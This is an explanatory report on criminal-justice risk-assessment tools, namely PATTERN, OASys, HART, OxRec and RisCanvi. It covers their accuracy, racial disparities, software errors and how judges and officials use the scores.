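The Bureau began using PATTERN in 2020, and a review published in January 2021 found mistakes in how its developers had scored and coded items. The Bureau corrected the misprinted points first, but did not adopt a version rebuilt from corrected data until 2022. NCJA's *DOJ Tweaks Risk Assessment Tool to Help Minority Prisoners* summarises an NPR investigation that found errors had put thousands of prisoners in the wrong risk band. The Bureau still gives credit for studying to people who are only on the waiting list for a school certificate course, whereas the tool's developers counted them as not enrolled.

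The rebuilt tool did not remove the racial gaps. In 2022, the Attorney General changed the general score's cut-offs, which reduced racial differences in risk bands, but the same score still did not correspond to the same risk across racial groups. This table covers the men's general scale and counts anyone in the medium or high band as flagged.

| Men | Flagged | False positive rate | Reoffending compared with white men with the same score |
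|---|---|---|---|
| White | 38% | 19% | – |
| Black | 59% | 41% | 6.6 percentage points lower |
| Hispanic | 39% | 23% | 4.3 points lower |
| Native American | 65% | 41% | 12.5 points higher |
| Asian | 26% | 12% | 9.3 points lower |

The last column compares men with the same score, so different base rates can't explain its results, though they could produce much of the gap in false positive rates. The general scale overstates the risk of Black men relative to white men, and the error has grown since the previous review. The comparison counts arrests, so if police arrest Black men more readily for the same conduct, the true overstatement is even larger. The violent scale understates Black men's relative risk, as they were 4.9 percentage points more likely than white men with the same score to be arrested for violence.

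The Bureau began working with the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 to collect reconviction data, which might replace arrests as the outcome. GAO reports that officials had not found an ideal solution by January 2026.

The most recent revalidation, published in August 2024, followed 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019. Ranking accuracy over three years was 0.775 for the men's general score, 0.770 for the men's violent score, 0.776 for the women's general score and 0.745 for the women's violent score. As with the English tools, many flags were wrong despite the good ranking. Only 32% of men in the medium and high bands for violence were arrested for a violent offense. The women's general scale failed to flag 64% of the women who reoffended.

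Scores from just before release ranked people by risk of reoffending more accurately than scores from early in the sentence. For men's general reoffending, ranking accuracy rose from 0.739 to 0.775. About 31% of men moved to a lower general risk band while in prison, and ageing accounted for about a third of the average fall in points. Of the men who moved down, 35.5% reoffended, compared with 47.4% of those who stayed in the same band. This doesn't prove that the programmes worked, because men who complete them may already be more determined to change.

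All these people left prison before PATTERN was in use, so the researchers reconstructed their scores from old records. Nobody in the study had a reason to take courses just to improve their score, as prisoners now do. If some prisoners enrol only for that reason, a completed course may become a weaker sign of lower risk. The next review was due to include the first people released after PATTERN came into use, though the pandemic would complicate the results.

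### State sentencing and parole

Judges in more than half the states see risk scores at sentencing in at least some cases, usually in a probation officer's report. Some states, such as Kentucky, require judges to consider the assessment, while others only permit it. The assessment is usually meant to help judges decide who can safely serve a sentence in the community and under what conditions.

Virginia has used risk scores in sentencing longer than most states. When it abolished parole in the 1990s, its legislature asked the state's sentencing commission to identify the lowest-risk quarter of non-violent offenders bound for prison. The commission built a point scale, which courts have used statewide since 2002. When someone facing prison scores below the cut-off, the sentencing guidelines suggest an alternative such as probation, which the judge can reject. The cut-off was originally based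 on a target for diverting people from prison, so the legislature did not have to decide what level of risk was acceptable. The original scale counted sex, employment and marital status as well as criminal record.

Virginia has also used risk to justify longer sentences. In 2001 it introduced a separate scale for sexual offences. A high score on this scale raises the top of the recommended range by 50%, 100% or 300%.

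Pennsylvania gives its risk score a smaller role in sentencing. The legislature asked for a sentencing tool in 2010, but several drafts met strong opposition and the final version did not take effect until 2020. The tool identifies people whose risk appears unusually low or high and advises the judge to get a fuller report on them, but it does not recommend a sentence. A wrong score can therefore waste time and money, but the judge should still learn more about the person before sentencing.

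States differ in how much a favourable score restricts a parole board's decision. New York's board must consider a COMPAS assessment, and if it refuses parole against the assessment's findings, it must give reasons specific to the prisoner. Michigan restricts its board much more. Its parole guidelines combine risk with conduct in prison and other factors. Under a 2018 law, if the guidelines show a high probability of parole, the board can refuse release only for "substantial and compelling" reasons.

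## Uses in England and Wales

England and Wales have a single prison and probation service, HMPPS, whose staff use one national risk-assessment system, OASys. In the United States, the tool varies by state and often by county. HMPPS officers must calculate OASys scores, which can influence a person's sentence, time in prison and supervision afterwards. The scores do not bind the courts or the Parole Board.

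### How an officer completes an assessment

Suppose Daniel has pleaded guilty to the burglary and the court wants a report before it sentences him. A probation officer reads the prosecution papers and earlier records, interviews him in private and fills in OASys. Daniel may also complete a questionnaire about himself. Two of the 12 OASys sections cover his criminal history and current offence, and the other ten cover areas related to his needs and risk (Hamilton and Ugwudike, *Behind the numbers*, 2023).

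Some entries, such as Daniel's age and convictions, come from the record, but many are the officer's opinion. The officer judges whether his housing is "suitable", which may depend on overcrowding, safety and trouble with the neighbours. The officer also decides whether he has a drinking problem and whether he is impulsive. The software then applies fixed weights to the answers and produces percentages. Two officers who judge Daniel differently could therefore give him different scores, even with no error in the calculation.

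The work is slow. In a 2006 study of 180 probation officers, one called OASys "the worst tax form you've ever seen".

### The predictors and their new names

HMPPS updated and renamed its predictors in early 2026. The table follows HMPPS's *Risk of Serious Harm Guidance 2020* (2020), last revised in March 2026. Each percentage is the chance of the stated type of proven reoffending within two years.

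| Current name | Earlier name | Outcome | Medium from | High from | Very high from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Reoffending Predictor (ARP) | OGRS | Any offence | – | – | – |
| Violent Reoffending Predictor (VRP) | OASys Violence Predictor | Non-sexual violence, mainly used for less serious offences such as common assault | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Sexual Reoffending Predictor, direct contact (DC-SRP) | OSP/C, then OSP/DC | Contact sexual offence | 0.60% | 2.11% | 5.31% |
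| Combined Serious Reoffending Predictor (CSRP) | RSR | Serious violent or sexual offence | 1% | 3% | 6.9% |

A second sexual predictor covers indecent images and indirect contact with children, and places men at one of three levels (0.43%, 3.33% or 10.31%). For a man with a sexual conviction, the CSRP combines both sexual scores with a score for serious violence. For someone with no sexual conviction, it is the serious-violence score alone.

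The ARP seems to be more than a renamed OGRS, although McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues describe it that way in *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (2026). OGRS3 used only static factors, whereas each of the non-sexual predictors now has a brief static version and an extended version that adds dynamic factors. The extended ARP also appears to have replaced the OASys General reoffending Predictor, which is listed as a separate predictor in the Prison Reform Trust's guide for prisoners, *Offender Management and Sentence Planning* (2018). HMPPS does not publish the new weights in its guidance, so readers can't tell from it how much the formulas have changed.

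The CSRP sets lower thresholds for its risk labels than the old RSR did. On the RSR, a score below 3% was low and a score of 6.9% or more was high. On the CSRP, low ends just under 1%, high begins at 3%, and 6.9% is very high. A person whose score stayed at 4% would therefore have moved from medium to high. HMPPS justifies paying attention to scores above 3% on the grounds that the average among people supervised in the community was about 1.6% in June 2023, and that most people scored lower.

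The labels still can't be compared across scales. If Daniel scored 25% on the VRP and 1.4% on the CSRP, his risk of violence would be labelled low and his risk of serious violence medium.

The serious-violence score also falls with each month a person spends in the community without a new conviction or a return to custody, up to 36 months. HMPPS describes this feature only for serious violence. If the ARP lacks it, the ARP may still overstate the risk of people who have avoided reconviction and custody, as OGRS3 did in the 2024 revalidation.

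### The officer's own rating of serious harm

Beside these percentages, the officer gives a separate rating of the risk of serious harm, meaning an event that is life-threatening or traumatic and from which recovery is likely to be difficult or impossible. This is structured professional judgement. The officer starts from the predictor most relevant to the harm in question, usually the CSRP. The officer then weighs the facts that raise or lower this person's risk, considers how soon harm could happen, and chooses one of four levels:

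- *Low* means that current evidence does not point to serious harm.
- *Medium* means that the person could cause it but probably won't unless circumstances change.
- *High* means that it could happen at any time.
- *Very high* means that it is more likely than not to happen imminently.

An officer can depart from the predictor's band but has to explain why. In one of HMPPS's worked examples, a man with a medium CSRP has been fighting in prison and has hidden a makeshift weapon in his cell. The prison dealt with this internally, so he has no new conviction and his score does not reflect it, but his officer rates him high. In another, a man who committed murder in his early twenties has spent six years in the community with steady work and a stable relationship, and his officer rates him low. The first example fits the Ministry of Justice's 2025 study of serious violence, which found that violence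 in prison was among the strongest warning signs for men.

The officer may also consider behaviour that was never proved in court. HMPPS tells staff to consider cases in which police questioned someone without charging him, and even cases that ended in acquittal, after checking how reliable the information is. This can help an officer recognise the risk from a man whose partner has repeatedly called the police but never gone to court. But an accusation that a jury rejected can also raise Daniel's harm rating, although it adds nothing to the criminal record that the formulas use.

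The CSRP doesn't cover child neglect or extremist offending, and it leaves out foreign convictions that the British authorities don't know about. HMPPS is also unsure how well it predicts newer offences such as non-fatal strangulation. These are good reasons to consider more than its scores, but HMPPS warns that when officers override the scores in domestic abuse cases, their predictions usually get worse.

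Officers have an incentive to err on the high side because they risk far less by rating someone too high than too low. The Probation Service reportedly dismissed an officer in 2022 for rating Damien Bendall medium risk instead of high after an arson conviction. Bendall received a suspended sentence and within three months had murdered his pregnant partner and three children. HMPPS used to warn staff not to inflate ratings out of anxiety or to obtain resources, but it removed this warning in January 2026, according to its revision history.

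### What the results affect

Risk scores are compulsory at sentencing but only inform the decision. HMPPS's *Probation Court Services Policy Framework* (2026) requires officers to calculate the CSRP and the ARP for every pre-sentence report, even one they deliver orally on the day. They must also screen for serious harm, and complete a full analysis if the screening shows it is needed. The pre-sentence report recommends a sentence, which the court can reject. Hamilton and Ugwudike found no specific guidance on how to use a score to choose a sentence, and no available data linking scores to the decisions they inform.

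Probation officers may not make recommendations on some questions. The Sentencing Act 2026 creates a presumption that courts will suspend certain prison sentences unless there are exceptional circumstances or a significant risk of harm to a particular individual. The Probation Service (2026) says that its reports will describe the risks but leave the court to decide whether an exception applies. Officers must also let the court decide whether someone is legally "dangerous", a finding that can lead to a life or extended sentence.

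Scores more directly affect how much information the court receives. In simple, low-risk cases, probation staff can replace the full report with a short check on whether a punishment such as unpaid work or a curfew is suitable, and the predictors help determine who is eligible for this check. The ARP also helps staff decide whether someone is suitable for an accredited rehabilitation programme, so HMPPS advises calculating it before the interview.

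Under HMPPS's rules, the reports its staff write for bail hearings give the court facts, such as whether an address is available. They do not assess risk or recommend for or against bail. Hamilton and Ugwudike include bail among the decisions that OASys informs, as does Statewatch's *UK*, an investigation by a civil liberties group, but these claims need correcting. An OASys assessment could still influence the decision indirectly. If the defendant is already on probation, the report must include his probation officer's view of his suitability for bail, and that officer may well have a recent assessment in mind. Someone with no previous contact with probation would normally have no OASys assessment at this stage.

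Prison staff must consult OASys when they reconsider a prisoner's security category, but the score doesn't determine the category. Parole boards may see results from several tools at once. The UK government's *Risk Assessment Guidance* lists the OASys predictor of sexual reoffending alongside specialist tools for violence and domestic abuse. A prisoner can also have different ratings for different types of reoffending, such as high for any reoffending and low for sexual reoffending. According to the College of Policing, police also use the sexual reoffending predictor, with a tool for dynamic factors, when they manage sexual offenders in the community.

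Assessed risk has its most direct effect on supervision. Since 1 October 2026, an ordinary fixed prison sentence has had three stages: custody, supervision in the community, and a final period on licence (Clinks, 2026). In the final period, lower-risk people are no longer actively supervised but can still be recalled to prison. Higher-risk people remain under supervision, and those managed jointly by police, prisons and probation stay in the second, intensive stage until the sentence ends, according to the *Sentencing Act implementation progression model* from Clinks, a charity that supports voluntary groups working in criminal justice.

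Probation is also introducing seven risk tiers, from A (the highest) to G. Clinks' *Probation reforms what has been announced* reports that each tier will have a maximum number of contacts and that statistical predictors will play a larger part. Daniel's officer may miss signs of trouble if his tier is too low. A tier that is too high gives him more appointments, and missing them can lead to recall. Clinks' *Sentencing Act implementation and associated probation changes* says that ending supervision early depends on evidence of progress and professional judgement as well as the risk assessment.

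### Wrong entries and the difficulty of correcting them

HMPPS staff completed 9,420 OASys assessments between 6 and 12 January 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2025). That was a fairly typical week, since they completed 476,474 over the year. The database held 7,090,636 assessments, some of them unfinished. This figure counts assessments, of which one person may have many, though it is often reported as more than seven million scores. Officials had already put the total at nearly seven million in 2014, so either many old records have since been removed or the two counts used different methods.

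At this volume, even a small error rate would affect thousands of people. Prisoners told Statewatch that their assessments listed the wrong offence, too many offences or facts about a co-defendant. Several Black and minority ethnic prisoners said assessors had labelled them as gang members without evidence. One man said he got the label because of the people he associated with in prison.

A wrongly recorded offence can change the predictor scores directly. A false gang label can influence the officer's own rating of harm, because HMPPS tells staff to look for gang membership even when there is no conviction.

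Mistakes can also persist. A man serving a life sentence compared his record to a snowball that picks up inaccurate entries as it rolls downhill. Another prisoner said that when he challenged a higher score, staff accused him of "offence paralleling behaviour", meaning conduct that resembles his crime. Sobanan Narenthiran, a former prisoner who now runs a social enterprise, said people often don't know what is in their assessment and staff tend to dismiss objections unless a lawyer is involved. Hamilton and Ugwudike add that prisoners can ask to see a completed assessment, but officials may refuse if they think it contains sensitive information.

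Some complaints are more about outdated assessments than inaccurate ones. "Oasys is who I was, not who I am now," one prisoner told the Prison Reform Trust. An inspectorate audit found that almost 20% of Black and minority ethnic prisoners had not had an assessment completed or reviewed in the previous year.

These are individual accounts, mostly anonymous, and they don't show how common such errors are. Prisoners also have an incentive to dispute a high score. But outsiders can't easily measure the error rate. When Hamilton and Ugwudike wrote in 2023, the ministry had not given independent scientists access to the data, citing data protection problems.

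Officially, HMPPS expects staff to trace important information to its original source, check it and record any conflicting evidence. The Ministry of Justice nevertheless refuses to release the OASys scoring manual. It argues that people who knew the exact criteria could tailor their answers to get a lower score, which would make it harder to identify their risks and needs. It also says it has already published a good deal about how the system works.

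This argument has some force for questions about drinking or temper, where the officer relies partly on what the person says, but little for another person's conviction recorded by mistake. A prisoner could get that mistake corrected without knowing how many points the conviction was worth, provided that he could see the entry and someone had to answer his objection.

### The replacement for OASys

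HMPPS is building a successor to OASys called Assess Risks, Needs and Strengths (ARNS). It began piloting a prototype in December 2024 and planned a national rollout in 2026. *Prisons and probation*, HMPPS's page on its digital projects, covers progress up to September 2026 and reports the national launch of only one part, the Sentence Plan, in April. It gives no date for replacing OASys, which the February and March 2026 rules for court reports and harm ratings still require. At the end of 2026, officers therefore appear to be using the renamed predictors within OASys alongside the new Sentence Plan.

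In a paper for the probation inspectorate, McClory-Tiarks and colleagues say that ARNS will produce risk assessments from actuarial data and should make it easier to add AI later. Staff already have AI tools that search case notes by meaning and summarise meetings. These tools can affect what an officer reads before answering the OASys questions, though they don't calculate a score.

In 2025, the government-commissioned Independent Sentencing Review proposed a larger role for prediction. It suggested AI tools that would assess whether someone is suitable for a community sentence by analysing behaviour, compliance history and other data. It also proposed an AI assistant that would support low-risk people and predict when someone is likely to breach the terms of supervision, so that officers could step in early or adjust its level.

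Records of breaches have the same weakness as records of arrests, because people under closer watch tend to have more of them. A tool trained on those records might recommend still closer supervision for the same people. In a statement published by the UK Parliament, ministers announced a tool that will provide a new source of breach data. It gives probation staff quick access to tagging data, including patterns of licence violations, with a pilot in June 2026 and a full rollout planned for that autumn.

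The Ministry of Justice's *AI action plan for justice* (2025) gives the risk of violence in custody as an example of what predictive models could assess. According to a ministry press release, the violence predictor analyses factors such as a prisoner's age and past involvement in violent incidents, so that officers can judge the threat on a wing and intervene. The ministry is also exploring predictive analytics for children in the youth justice system, and set up an expert panel on the subject in June 2026.

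### Durham's HART

Durham police had already used machine learning much earlier in the criminal justice process, when officers decide what to do with a suspect at the police station. They developed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) with Geoffrey Barnes, a criminologist at Cambridge University, and began using it in 2016.

HART helped custody officers choose people for Checkpoint, a scheme that offered suspects an alternative to prosecution. Suspects agreed to a four-month contract, which might include drug treatment or making amends to the victim, and avoided a conviction if they kept to it and did not reoffend. The scheme was meant for people at moderate risk. A high risk rating counted against admitting a suspect, while low-risk suspects could receive something less demanding. The officer made the final decision.

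*Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (2018), by Oswald, Grace, Urwin and Barnes, describes how HART worked. The developers trained it on about 104,000 custody events in Durham from 2008 to 2012, using what each suspect did in the two years after each custody event. They classed suspects who committed a serious offence, such as murder, grievous bodily harm or robbery, as high risk, those who committed only lesser offences as moderate risk, and those who committed no new offence as low risk.

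The model was a random forest of 509 decision trees. Each tree sorted the suspect into one of the three groups, and the group with the most votes became the forecast. The trees used 34 items, of which 29 concerned past offending. The others were age, sex, two versions of the suspect's postcode and the number of police intelligence reports about him. All the data came from Durham's own records, so a man with a long record in Newcastle, which has a different police force, could look much safer than he was.

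The developers deliberately made HART err towards over-prediction because they considered releasing a dangerous suspect a worse mistake than overestimating the risk from a harmless one. The model therefore makes fewer mistakes of the first kind but more of the second. Any cut-off involves this trade-off, but here the developers built their choice into the model before an officer saw the forecast. As a result, a harmless suspect could face four months of unnecessary conditions, or a prosecution that he might otherwise have avoided.

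When the developers tested HART on suspects from 2013, it put about 63% of them in the right risk group, compared with 68.5% in the data used to build it. The BBC reported that low-risk forecasts were right 98% of the time and high-risk forecasts 88%. The BBC's figures probably count only the worst errors, meaning that 2% of people rated low risk went on to commit a serious offence and 12% of those rated high risk committed no offence. By that measure, the forecast for a man rated high risk who was later caught shoplifting would count as correct, although HART had predicted a serious offence.

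HART's use of postcodes caused the most controversy. Critics feared a feedback loop in which police concentrate on areas with high scores, make more arrests there and so push the scores higher. In 2018 the campaign group Big Brother Watch revealed that HART also used Mosaic, a marketing database from the credit company Experian that sorts households into types with names such as "Disconnected Youth" and "Asian Heritage". A suspect's forecast could therefore depend partly on how Experian classified his neighbours.

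Oswald and colleagues replied that no single item decided a forecast, because each postcode affected it only in combination with many other facts. That makes the effect of a postcode hard to trace, but doesn't show that it was small. They also said an updated version was meant to drop one of the two postcode items. Even without any postcodes, the 29 items on past offending would have partly reflected where police had made arrests.

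Durham police used HART for 22,265 assessments of about 12,200 people, according to figures obtained by the campaign group Fair Trials. The tool rated the person's risk as high in 3,292 assessments, moderate in 12,262 and low in 6,711. By 2021 the force had stopped using it, citing the resources needed to keep refining and updating the model.

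## Uses in other countries

Dutch probation officers used OxRec, the regression formula that Beaudry and colleagues tested on people leaving English prisons, daily from April 2018 until February 2026. They ran it about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. Their software contained mistakes from the start that nobody noticed for seven years.

### How OxRec reached the courts

If the police had arrested Daniel in Utrecht and the prosecutor had asked the probation service for advice, a probation officer would have read his file, talked to him and perhaps to his family, and filled in the RISC. The RISC is a questionnaire on nine subjects, including housing, money, friends, addiction and attitude, and the officer decides how to weigh the answers.

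The last tool was OxRec, for which the officer entered 13 facts about Daniel: sex, age, time in detention, current and past violence, marital status, education, work, income, neighbourhood, alcohol misuse, drug misuse and mental health problems. The formula is a Cox regression, which resembles logistic regression but models how soon people reoffend. For violent reoffending, drug misuse adds 0.4117 to the total and being a woman subtracts 1.364.

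The software showed the officer four percentages, for the risk of any reoffending and of violent reoffending, each within one year and within two. It also gave each type of reoffending a risk label. Any reoffending was labelled medium from 30% and high from 50%, and violent reoffending was labelled medium from 10% and high from 30%.

The software copied these results into the officer's report. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the report went to the client, the prosecutor and the judge. It recommended conditions such as treatment or a ban on visiting certain places, and could influence the sentence the prosecutor asked for, the court's choice of prison or a decision on early release. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) reported finding references to OxRec in 97 published judgments. Dutch courts publish only some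 of their judgments, so the true number is higher.

### The three software faults

The inspectorate published its findings on 12 February 2026. Its staff had compared the program code with the published formula and found three faults, all present since 2018.

The first fault was that the software swapped OxRec's two formulas, using the one for prisoners on everyone else and the other one on prisoners. The prisoners' formula gives higher results for the same answers. In a hypothetical case, two people with identical answers should have scored 54% if in prison and 46% if not. The software would have reversed these figures, rating the prisoner medium risk instead of high and the other person high instead of medium.

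The software's second fault was to treat people who had spent less than six months in detention as non-prisoners. The swap then gave them the prisoners' formula, which was the right one, so the two faults cancelled out for them.

The third error was a wrong weight. In the formula for any reoffending, the software added 0.512 to the total for drug misuse instead of 0.571, which slightly understated the risk for people who misuse drugs. Under the standard Cox model calculation, a correct risk of 50% would have come out at about 48%.

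Two of the original formula's items were also missing because the probation service had chosen to leave them out. It excluded migrant background because using it would breach the constitutional ban on discrimination, and severe mental illness, such as psychosis, because the Dutch data did not record it. The software gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migrant background, since 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners in the original data had one. It also assumed that nobody had a severe mental illness, which understated the risk of those who did. The usual way to drop an item is instead to fit all the weights again without it.

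Together, these problems meant OxRec had never produced the percentage its developers intended. The inspectorate used a simulation to estimate the size of the errors.

| | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct band | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Band too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Band too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Average understatement | 4.9 points | 1.0 point |
| Average overstatement | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

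About 21% of the results for any reoffending and 6% of those for violence therefore fell in the wrong band, usually one that was too low. The errors were smaller for violence because the two swapped formulas differ less there.

### What the 21% measures

The 21% is a share of possible combinations of answers, although ministers and members of parliament have treated it as a share of real cases. The inspectorate listed every possible combination, more than 2.9 million in all, and ran each through both the intended formula and the faulty software. Each combination counted once, however rare it is in practice, so half of them describe someone with a severe mental illness. Three of the four possible answers on time in detention are six months or more, so long-term prisoners are probably heavily over-represented too. The software understated the risk of both groups.

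The swap had the opposite effect for people outside prison, overstating their risk. If they made up most of the real caseload, overstated risks may have been much more common in practice than in the simulation.

The figure also covers more than software faults. The intended formula in the simulation included migrant background, so some of the "errors" come from leaving out an item that the probation service had good reason to leave out. The figure counts departures from the intended formula, and the inspectorate did not check whether the faulty scores were worse at predicting reoffending.

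There were already doubts about how well the intended formula suited Dutch offenders. Its developers had tested it on 15,401 people from 2011 and 2012 and found that it greatly overestimated reoffending, so they scaled everyone's result down. Ranking accuracy was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden. The two countries also defined 11 of the 13 items differently. In the Swedish data, for example, work meant paid work, while Dutch officers also counted volunteering and looking after children.

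The inspectorate criticised OxRec for relying on Swedish data that were 16 to 24 years old. Seena Fazel, one of the developers, told NL Times (2026) that this was incorrect because his team had revised the model for the Dutch population and published the results. The two accounts are compatible, because the revision corrected the average by scaling the results down but still used data from Swedish prisoners to determine how much each item counted relative to the others, such as drugs compared with unemployment.

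### Neighbourhood and income

In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that OxRec's neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because some neighbourhoods have many residents with a migrant background. Sander Dekker, then the responsible minister, replied to questions in the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2020) that the neighbourhood score selected people by socio-economic status, not by ethnicity. This does not answer the objection, since a measure of poverty can still put one ethnic group at a disadvantage.

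The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards both neighbourhood and income as likely stand-ins for race or nationality. An agency may use them only if it meets strict conditions, including showing that they substantially improve the predictions, that no reasonable alternative exists and that the benefits outweigh the harm. The inspectorate found that the probation service had met none of these conditions and concluded that the current use of OxRec was unlawful.

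The probation service had defended the neighbourhood score by pointing out that it changed the result by only 0 to 2 percentage points on average. Such a small effect limits the harm, but it also makes the score hard to justify, because the score can hardly improve the predictions much. Nobody had tested the formula without it, and the effect of removing income is also unknown.

The government has been more cautious than the inspectorate. In written answers to an MP (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Coenradie*, 2026), State Secretary Van Bruggen agreed that ignoring such factors could make predictions less realistic. The probation service will remove the factors only if it finds that the unequal treatment they cause is unjustified.

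### The coin toss

Officers could depart from OxRec if they gave reasons, but they were told in a training podcast to take the tool seriously because their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. The podcast also covered cases where OxRec gave a low rating but the officer thought the risk was medium. The officer could check whether the score was only a point or two below medium and adjust their professional judgement accordingly.

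The comparison with a coin has little support, because Dutch officers had just completed the RISC, a form of structured judgement, and so were not relying on unaided judgement.

The software displayed OxRec's result and immediately asked for the officer's own conclusion. The inspectorate saw a risk that the result would anchor the officer's conclusion. Officers agreed with OxRec in 78% of cases, but that figure doesn't measure how often they would have reached the same conclusion without it. Of the five officers the inspectorate interviewed, some gave OxRec as much weight as their own assessment or used it to decide doubtful cases. Others said they still had to justify their whole assessment and could disagree with the tool.

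Officers also could not see which answers had raised a score, although the weights were public. An officer who doubted a result could not easily have traced it to the wrong formula.

### The pause

The inspectorate warned the probation service and the ministry in mid-2025. According to the government's response, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the probation service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn. It also made other changes, which the ministry does not specify. If these did not fix the six-month fault, correcting the swap will have created a new error, because people who had spent a short time in detention would then have been scored with the formula for non-prisoners.

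The probation service stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the findings came out. Officers continued to use the RISC to advise courts about the risk of reoffending, and a second officer or a group of colleagues checked the result. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs* (2026), Van Bruggen explained that the service could not have paused OxRec earlier because so many officers needed new working arrangements. Courts could therefore still receive OxRec scores for at least half a year after the warning, and the formulas were still swapped for the first months of that period.

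An MP asked how many violent offenders had been released early because of the faults. Van Bruggen, the state secretary, replied that nobody could establish this, because every piece of advice rested on a human judgement that could not be reconstructed. When asked, Van Bruggen also said that nobody had demonstrably been punished too heavily, but this is not very reassuring if the effects can't be reconstructed.

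The scores are easier to check than the advice. The inspectorate noted that the probation service could have refitted the formula using data collected since 2018, which implies that the service kept officers' entries. If so, it could recalculate old scores and identify the people whose reports gave the wrong band. Their defence lawyers could then decide whether the score had mattered in each case. The government did not mention this option in its replies.

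The aim is to bring OxRec back once the probation service has checked all the software, assessed the privacy risks and examined the disputed items. The government promised parliament an update in autumn 2026. It is unclear whether OxRec has returned. The Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* lists it as "in use", but that entry dates from December 2025, before the pause.

### Dutch tools still in service

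The pause did not cover three point scales for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. The STATIC-99R has ten static items, the STABLE-2007 has 13 dynamic items, and the ACUTE-2007 has seven items that can change quickly, such as access to potential victims. The inspectorate found no errors in how the software scored them. The manuals require the results to be combined, but the software does not do this, so officers must do it themselves. As far as the probation service's records show, no one had tested the STABLE-2007 or the ACUTE-2007 on Dutch offenders.

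These tools give officers a label without a percentage. On the STATIC-99R, "high" starts at a 19.6% chance of reoffending, whereas OxRec's "high" started at 50% for any offence. An officer used to OxRec could easily overestimate the risk posed by someone rated "high" on the STATIC-99R.

When Dutch police question a young person as a suspect, a tool called Preselect Recidive automatically uses police records to rate the risk of reoffending as low, medium or high. It uses static factors such as age at first offence and the number of incidents in which the young person was a suspect. It also counts incidents in which the young person was only "involved", and those in which someone they live with was a suspect. Officials meeting under the prosecutor's direction use the rating to decide whether the young person needs a fuller assessment.

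In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Kathmann en Mutluer* (2025), the government defended these items by saying that exposure to crime predicts reoffending and that the rating does not determine guilt or punishment. The police stop counting a suspicion after an acquittal, or if the prosecutor drops the case because the suspicion was mistaken. This suggests that a suspicion still counts if the case is dropped for lack of evidence. The police also had to stop some staff from using risk scores for purposes other than those meetings.

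A 2023 test showed that Preselect had become less accurate since its introduction in 2013. The government judged its accuracy still acceptable and kept the tool while developers worked on a new version.

In the fuller assessment, called Ritax, a professional scores risk and protective factors in nine areas, such as family, mental health and aggression, and the tool adds up the scores. The Child Protection Board uses the resulting profile to advise on whether a young person can leave pretrial detention and what help or supervision would suit him. Youth probation officers then use it to plan and review that supervision.

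### RisCanvi in Catalonia

Catalan prisons use RisCanvi, a logistic regression with 43 factors, to rate each prisoner as low, medium or high risk. Prison social workers, psychologists and lawyers consider this rating when they write their own evaluations. According to Singh and Castillo, courts consider these evaluations when they rule on parole and on changes to a prisoner's "degree", the category that determines how strict the prisoner's conditions are. Staff also use RisCanvi to plan rehabilitation programmes. Both staff and judges are free to disagree with the rating.

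Every prisoner should have a new assessment every six months, but the gaps are often longer. Complete assessments are reliably available only near the end of a sentence, partly because Catalan law requires one before release. A prisoner who applies for more freedom halfway through his sentence may therefore have a two-year-old assessment that doesn't reflect that he has since stopped using drugs.

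An outside audit in 2024 by the data company Dribia found that RisCanvi missed a large share of the people who went on to reoffend. A "low" label is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. The audit also found that false positive rates differed significantly between Spanish nationals and foreigners. Singh and Castillo found reoffending rates of 42% among foreigners and 37% among nationals, and this difference in base rates could account for some of the gap.

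## What judges and officials do with the scores

Most officials who see a risk score are free to disagree with it, as judges and prison staff in Catalonia are with RisCanvi. A score can therefore forecast better than a person does without improving the decisions people make with it. Judges may ignore a good forecast or follow it only for some defendants. Their decisions may also have little effect on how anyone behaves.

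### People against formulas

*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared COMPAS with 400 people recruited online. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The descriptions gave only sex, age, current charge, and numbers of earlier adult and juvenile offences. The participants, who had little or no expertise in criminal justice, were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A linear formula with two items was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which had 137.

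Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the experiment's set-up had favoured the humans. Participants saw only a few highly predictive facts, learned after every answer whether they were right, and judged a group in which about half reoffended. A judge has a thick file, hears about outcomes late or never, and often must predict rare events. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 people and varied all three conditions. The table shows the share of correct predictions for the two sets of Broward County cases.

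| Outcome | Base rate | People without feedback | People with feedback | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 48% | 62% | 64% | 65% |
| New arrest for violence | 11% | 60% | 83% | 89% |

The first row reproduces Dressel and Farid's result. In the second row, the humans are much less accurate than COMPAS, more because they overestimated the risk than because COMPAS was skillful. Predicting that nobody would be violent would also have been right 89% of the time, and the researchers had repeatedly told participants the base rate.

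Ranking people by risk gives a fairer comparison between humans and formulas. Lin and colleagues used a different tool, the LSI-R, a checklist that covers work and drug use as well as criminal record. When participants saw only the original five facts, they ranked people about as well as the formulas did. Ten more facts improved a logistic regression's ranking but improved the participants' ranking little or not at all. In one state, where 9% of the group went back to prison, the half that participants thought riskiest contained 58% of those who returned, hardly better than the 50% expected from picking at random. The half rated riskiest by the LSI-R contained 74%, and the half rated riskiest by the regression contained 80%.

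So formulas have their clearest advantage when there is a lot of information to combine, as there usually is in court. The participants weren't judges, though, and Scientific American reported that researchers on the earlier study contested the new results. The 31 direct comparisons that Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues pooled in 2025 are better evidence on professionals, and they also favour the tools.

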